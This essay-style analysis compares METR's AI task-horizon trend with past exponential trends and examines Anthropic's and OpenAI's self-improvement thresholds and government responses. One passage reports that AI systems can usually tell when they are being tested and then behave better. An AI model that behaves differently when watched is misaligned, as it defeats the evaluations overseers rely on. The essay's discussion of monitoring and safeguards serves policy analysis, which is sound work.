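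Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic relied on METR's trend when he wrote *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* in September 2025. He argued that people saw AI systems make mistakes and wrongly concluded that AI would never do the work well. He thought politicians and journalists had made the same error in early 2020, when they treated a pandemic as a remote possibility although extrapolation already showed it coming. He predicted that AI would be able to work independently for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. METR's central estimate passed 8 hours in February, but that doesn't mean AI systems could work unattended for that long.

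In 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also drew the comparison with early 2020. People at AI companies see new models before the public does, so their opinion carries some weight. But their companies also raise money on the expectation of rapid growth, as telecom firms did when they repeated the claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days.

COVID-19 in early 2020 is a persuasive example partly because the growth continued. Someone who reasoned the same way about Ebola in September 2014 would have expected hundreds of thousands of cases, although the epidemic was already receding in Liberia. So the comparison with COVID-19 shows that ignoring an exponential trend can be disastrous, but not that the trend in AI task horizons will continue.

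Other writers have chosen different precedents. Nguyen and Fithian note that Kevin Roose of The New York Times compared METR's chart to Moore's law, and that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared it to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide in the air. Steinhardt hopes the chart could guide strategy on AI risk as the Keeling Curve did for the climate. The Keeling Curve is a mixed example, since governments accepted the measurements long before they did much about emissions.

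The strongest reply to all these comparisons accepts that AI will keep improving quickly. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, calls AI transformative but argues that changes in people and organisations will set the pace of its effects more than its capabilities will. A virus spreads without anyone choosing to adopt it, but a hospital or a court has to decide to use an AI system, reorganise its work and settle who is liable for mistakes. This is a good reason not to use METR's chart to predict a date for mass unemployment. The argument is less reassuring about criminals, who need no approval, or about AI companies, which can use their own models immediately. The paper takes the automation of AI research seriously, though it doesn't assume that this will end in superintelligence.

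### Five trends compared

The table compares the task horizon with the quantities that people followed in the earlier cases.

| | COVID-19 infections | Components per chip | CFCs | Carbon dioxide | AI task horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | About 3 days | About 2 years | About 6 years until 1974 | About 33 years (excess in the air) | About 4 months |
| Relation to harm | Infections are the harm | Little harm | Known reactions, size disputed | Known physics, size uncertain | Disputed |
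| What drives growth | Contact between people | Investment | Sales | Fuel use | Investment, and increasingly AI itself |
| What slows it | Immunity and distancing | Physical limits and cost | Law and substitutes | Law and cheaper alternatives | Unknown |
| Who gains from growth | Nobody | Chipmakers and customers | Producers and users | Producers and users | AI companies and users |
| If the source stops | Cases fall within weeks | Chips stay as they are | Gas remains for decades | Gas remains for centuries | Existing systems stay as capable |

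### From ability to harm

The infections of 2020 were plainly harmful in themselves, but a long task horizon leads to disaster only if safeguards fail and either someone uses an AI system to do damage or the system does damage unprompted. METR's test measures only what AI systems can do. METR is separately studying whether they would take catastrophic actions in practice, which is difficult because the systems can usually tell when they are being tested and then behave better.

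CFCs are a closer match than COVID-19 in this respect, since governments restricted them while the link to harm was still in dispute. This showed that people can act before settling the whole argument. But Molina and Rowland could write down each reaction, and other chemists could test the theory with a balloon. For carbon dioxide, a formula even converts concentration into trapped heat. Nothing like this exists for AI, and no one can calculate the task horizon at which serious danger begins.

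The ozone hole is also a warning against relying on a single danger level, because it opened at a much lower concentration of CFCs than any model had implied. AI could likewise cause serious harm in a way nobody is measuring, at a task horizon most people consider safe.

Fast growth makes some disagreements about the danger level less important. Suppose one person thinks serious danger begins when AI can do a month's work, about 170 hours, and another thinks it begins at ten years' work, about 20,000 hours. These levels differ by a factor of nearly 120, but if the task horizon doubles every 3.6 months, AI would reach them about two years apart. A new law or inspectorate may take at least that long to have an effect. This calculation assumes that the task horizon is still a meaningful measure for tasks of that length, and it doesn't address the view that long horizons aren't dangerous at all.

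### What could slow the growth or speed it up?

Epidemiologists know which measures slow an epidemic and that immunity will eventually slow it too. There is no comparable theory of task horizons. Task horizons have grown because companies spent more on computing power, hired researchers and found better ways to train models, so Moore's law is a better precedent than epidemics.

Two lessons from the chip industry apply to AI. First, companies that expect a trend to continue have a reason to invest, and their investment helps it continue, but investment could not push clock speeds past a physical limit. Second, forecasters can anticipate a slowdown by asking which sources of growth are nearly used up, as Gordon Moore did in 1975. *METR Time Horizons* tries to do this for AI. It attributes the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards its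 successes. While reinforcement learning was a small part of the computing budget, companies could expand it quickly. Once it makes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget, so *METR Time Horizons* predicted slower progress in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate doesn't show a slowdown yet.

Chipmakers had a shared roadmap that listed the coming obstacles and when each would arrive. AI companies have published nothing similar, so Moore's law is a poor guide to when the growth in task horizons will end.

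AI differs most from all the earlier cases because it can do some of the work that improves AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and that AI's own research was probably the main reason. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. For progress to keep accelerating, the whole loop has to be strong enough even with fixed computing power.

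The second step is the most doubtful. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, so a shortage of it may limit how much extra labour helps. Davidson thinks the twofold speed-up rules out the most pessimistic views of this bottleneck, but doesn't rule out a bottleneck that appears later. He now thinks full automation of AI research will probably come sooner than he had expected, but he is only moderately more confident than before that it would set off runaway progress.

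Small changes in the doubling time can shift a long-range forecast by years. Going from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take about eight years of full-time work requires ten doublings. If the first takes 3.6 months and the rate stays steady, all ten take three years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they take just under two years, and if each takes 10% more, nearly five. The fast and slow paths complete the third doubling only about two months apart, so a government watching the trend would have little warning of which one it was on. Utilities in the 1970s mainly had to worry about growth slowing, but task horizons could grow either more slowly or faster than extrapolated.

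### Who gains from waiting?

AI companies sell better products when task horizons grow, as chipmakers did when transistors shrank, whereas nobody made money because infections doubled. The Intel episode is therefore the more worrying part of the chip precedent. Intel kept building faster processors because customers wanted them, even though its own researchers had warned about heat. An AI company whose own staff warn about its technology is in a similar position.

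The market pressure that rescued Intel may not help with AI. Processors that ran too hot were bad for their buyers, so Intel soon suffered in the market for its mistake. Customers will also reject an AI system that does their work badly. But if a model helps someone attack a third party, the buyer may be satisfied, and competition alone won't correct the problem.

The climate precedent also applies to AI. A company or country that slows down alone bears the burden and may lose ground to its rivals, while everyone shares any gain in safety. Better forecasts did not solve that problem for carbon dioxide and are unlikely to solve it for AI. The problem should be easier to solve for AI in one respect, because only a few companies train the most capable models, whereas nearly everyone uses fossil fuels.

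The small number of producers also made it easier to limit CFCs, but CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, and the company could sell the replacements. AI is the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and no substitute offers the same abilities without the risks. The ozone treaty's low cost is therefore the part of that precedent least likely to apply to AI.

### Delays in measuring and acting

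Like infection counts, the latest published horizon is always somewhat out of date. METR needs at least one or two weeks to test a model, often waits longer to publish, and skips some models. It publishes results only for public models, and the leading companies have stronger ones that they haven't released. If the best unreleased model is four months ahead of the published record, true horizons are already about twice as long as the chart shows. Britain similarly underestimated infections in early 2020, when it tested mainly travellers.

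Growth in task horizons would in principle be simpler to stop than the build-up of a long-lived gas. CFCs and carbon dioxide keep accumulating even at constant emissions, but if companies stopped improving their models, horizons would stay roughly where they were. Most of the delay in responding would therefore come from politics and negotiation rather than physics. However, a company that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) cannot recall the copies, so a dangerous open model could remain available for as long as a CFC molecule stays in the air.

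New Zealand's lockdown suggests that acting early is one way to deal with such a noisy indicator. The government had the wrong doubling time, but the error did little damage because the lockdown began well before the last safe moment. A single estimate of a task horizon can be several times too high or too low, so the measurements are not precise enough to support a plan to wait for the last safe moment. Acting early also carries risk, as India's lockdown showed, so the precedent favours early measures that people can sustain while the evidence improves.

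## Is the AI trend being acted on?

By late 2026 most people who followed AI closely had seen the trend, and many believed it would continue. AI companies have acted on it mainly by investing in it, much as chipmakers did with Moore's law. In November Anthropic decided that it had met its safety policy's threshold for dramatically faster progress, but the policy does not require it to slow down. Governments quote task horizons in official reports, though none seems to have made a decision involving significant sacrifice because of them.

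### Forecasts that were too low

Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most, but his own forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was also far too low. He predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

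People much closer to the research made the same kind of mistake. METR's team did not expect the speed-up it later found at Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The best-documented forecast doesn't fit exponential growth bias well, although the bias would produce errors in this direction. In January, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, while a straight line through the horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 would have reached only about 14 hours by then. The bias can't easily explain Todd's error on FrontierMath either, because a score capped at 100% can't keep doubling.

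Other causes fit better. Outsiders see the best AI systems late, and Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen one big jump and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Some experts also doubted what companies told them. In the spring, Anthropic suggested that its newest model made its staff about four times as productive, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged a true fourfold speed-up very unlikely. Others had a specific reason to expect a slowdown, such as the limit on reinforcement learning described in *METR Time Horizons*.

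The bias may still explain much of the public's error, though many people don't follow the subject. Todd's scores also cover a single period of fast growth, when anyone who extrapolated boldly looked good, as telecom investors would have in 1999.

Showing the doubling time can help people who misjudge compounding, but people who distrust a company's figures need someone independent to check them.

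### A threshold for the speed of progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The version in force since 8 July 2026 has a threshold for AI that automates AI research, because such systems could make every other danger arrive sooner. Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

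The normal rate is either the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which computing power triples and training methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. At twice that rate, two years' progress happens in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, training methods have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years. In this example, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast.

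Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers themselves would have to be. They need computing power to test their ideas, so she uses a simple model in which labour L and experiments C matter equally:

research speed = √(L · C)

If C stays the same, doubling or tripling research speed takes four to nine times as much labour. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate to perhaps ten times, a figure she calls very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times, but their guesses are weak support for her estimate, since programmers in METR's early trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

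### Has Anthropic crossed it?

METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, and that METR took no payment. Their main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

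The result depends on the method. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR's overall estimate was about 2, but its researchers would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers were also confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

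Even if both central estimates are right, they don't settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate, and the current rate is only about 1.7 times that. Cotra compared current progress with the old rate and concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Someone who compares it with the expected rate without AI, as the policy also requires, could conclude that it had not.

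Anthropic's position changed within weeks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. The table includes all three alongside other assessments.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, risk report | Progress is faster, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Anthropic, prospectus | It may notice a speed-up only afterwards |
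| 2 November | Anthropic, first amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and it had noticed an earlier speed-up only afterwards |
| 5 November | METR | Progress has roughly doubled, and Anthropic may have crossed the threshold by mid-July |
| 6 November | Cotra | Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold |
| 9 November | Anthropic, on its new model Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though that is uncertain |
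| 10 November | Anthropic, second amendment | It has met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

According to Zinner, METR calculated that the figures in the private version of the August report implied a factor of 1.97. That is below 2, so the public statement was literally true, but the measurement is too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold in July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little catastrophic risk.

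Anthropic had good reason to count a doubling that it only expected. If it waited for a full year of data at the doubled rate, it would make two years' progress before it was sure. But outsiders cannot check an expectation. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind or say how much acceleration it expected from them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster.

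### What the threshold requires

At the threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious research on security and more systematic tests of whether its models have dangerous goals. It also plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It will report on all this, subject to outside review. Anthropic recommends much stricter measures for the industry, including controls that even a company's chief executive could not easily get around, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

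It promises to delay development as needed in only two situations:

- It has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor. It would then delay until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with a similarly capable model can make such a case. It would then delay until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs.

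These promises leave out the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't commit to it. Reaching the threshold therefore triggers more security, monitoring and reporting, but triggers a slowdown only under narrow conditions.

The policy used to be stricter. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February 2026 rewrite broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious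 argument, familiar from climate negotiations, but it also means that a competitor's behaviour can free Anthropic from having to slow down when a slowdown might matter most.

Anthropic has also revised the threshold itself, in April and July. Since July, it no longer covers cases in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors keep overall progress steady. The change deserves some suspicion because it took effect a week before the date by which METR thinks the company may have crossed the threshold. However, it doesn't seem to have helped Anthropic, because overall progress had sped up. Anthropic also published the change and its reasons. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company may rewrite the policy again.

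### What Anthropic has done so far

When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it said it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one planned measure that it had finished in October, almost three months early, an automated system that searches for ways around the safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic also let METR's staff in and allowed them to publish unwelcome conclusions. METR had already done so in May, when it found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026).

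These steps are useful, and opening the company to METR just before a stock market listing carried some risk. But they cost little compared with what Anthropic is spending to make the trend continue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. In his reading, Anthropic's business plan centers on using AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

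Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless wants the industry to slow down. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that he called for this on 12 September, while METR's staff were at the company. In November he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Tom's Hardware had reported in June that Anthropic would slow or pause only if its leading rivals verifiably did the same.

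DuPont took a similar position on CFCs in 1986, when it supported a limit for all producers. A company can sincerely hold this position and still change nothing until governments act.

### OpenAI's threshold

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a higher threshold and a more drastic response. One way to reach its "critical" level for AI self-improvement is to make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable protections.

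OpenAI's promise to halt is much stronger than a promise of extra monitoring, but the halt would come late. OpenAI would have to stop only after four months at five times the old speed, by which time it would have made 20 months of progress at the old rate. Anthropic's threshold would be reached earlier but requires less of the company.

### What governments have done

Official reports now include task-horizon figures. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, found that AI agents could reliably complete some software tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight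 months.

Ministers have therefore had a chance to see the trend, but these documents don't commit them to anything. The international report, by design, makes no policy recommendations. It also appears only about once a year, and in that time task horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold.

The main laws on advanced AI use a different indicator, the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶. These developers must document how they manage the risks and report serious incidents, among other duties. Legislators deserve credit for setting these thresholds before a disaster forced them to. But complying costs a large AI company little, and the requirements do not become stricter as task horizons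 grow.

The US federal government has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, Chan and Huamani report. President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" in September, according to the Associated Press, but created a task force on superintelligence three weeks later. In November he told Reuters that he didn't mind guardrails if they left the country close to China. Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

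The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents, according to Axios. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

Talks and task forces require too little commitment to count as acting on a trend, though they can lead to stronger measures. The Vienna Convention on ozone contained no controls, but the Montreal Protocol, which did, followed 30 months later. At the latest doubling time, AI task horizons would grow more than 300-fold in that time.

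### Should governments wait?

A government could reasonably want better evidence before restricting AI development. METR's estimate rests largely on well-specified tasks and on data that outsiders cannot examine. Progress may slow, and even if it doesn't, hospitals and firms may take years to change how they work, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue. Anthropic concedes that its threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", so legislators with less information could easily write a worse one. A country that restricted its own companies might lose ground to less careful rivals. Delay would also harm patients if, as Amodei expects, AI speeds up the search for treatments for major diseases.

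The main argument for acting now is that responses take time. Task horizons would roughly triple during a six-month wait for better data, and a new law might then take another two years to have an effect. Cotra thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. That date alone is a poor basis for planning, but Davidson, who doubts that runaway progress is inevitable, still expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster, and doesn't think society could handle even that.

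The reasons for waiting are strongest when a measure is expensive or hard to reverse, such as a long national pause, and much weaker when it would let a government respond faster later. Taiwan's plane inspections in December 2019 were a cheap early step of this second kind. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably to give officials the evidence that the companies already have. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then examine the redacted data and forecasts in confidence, without giving them to competitors.
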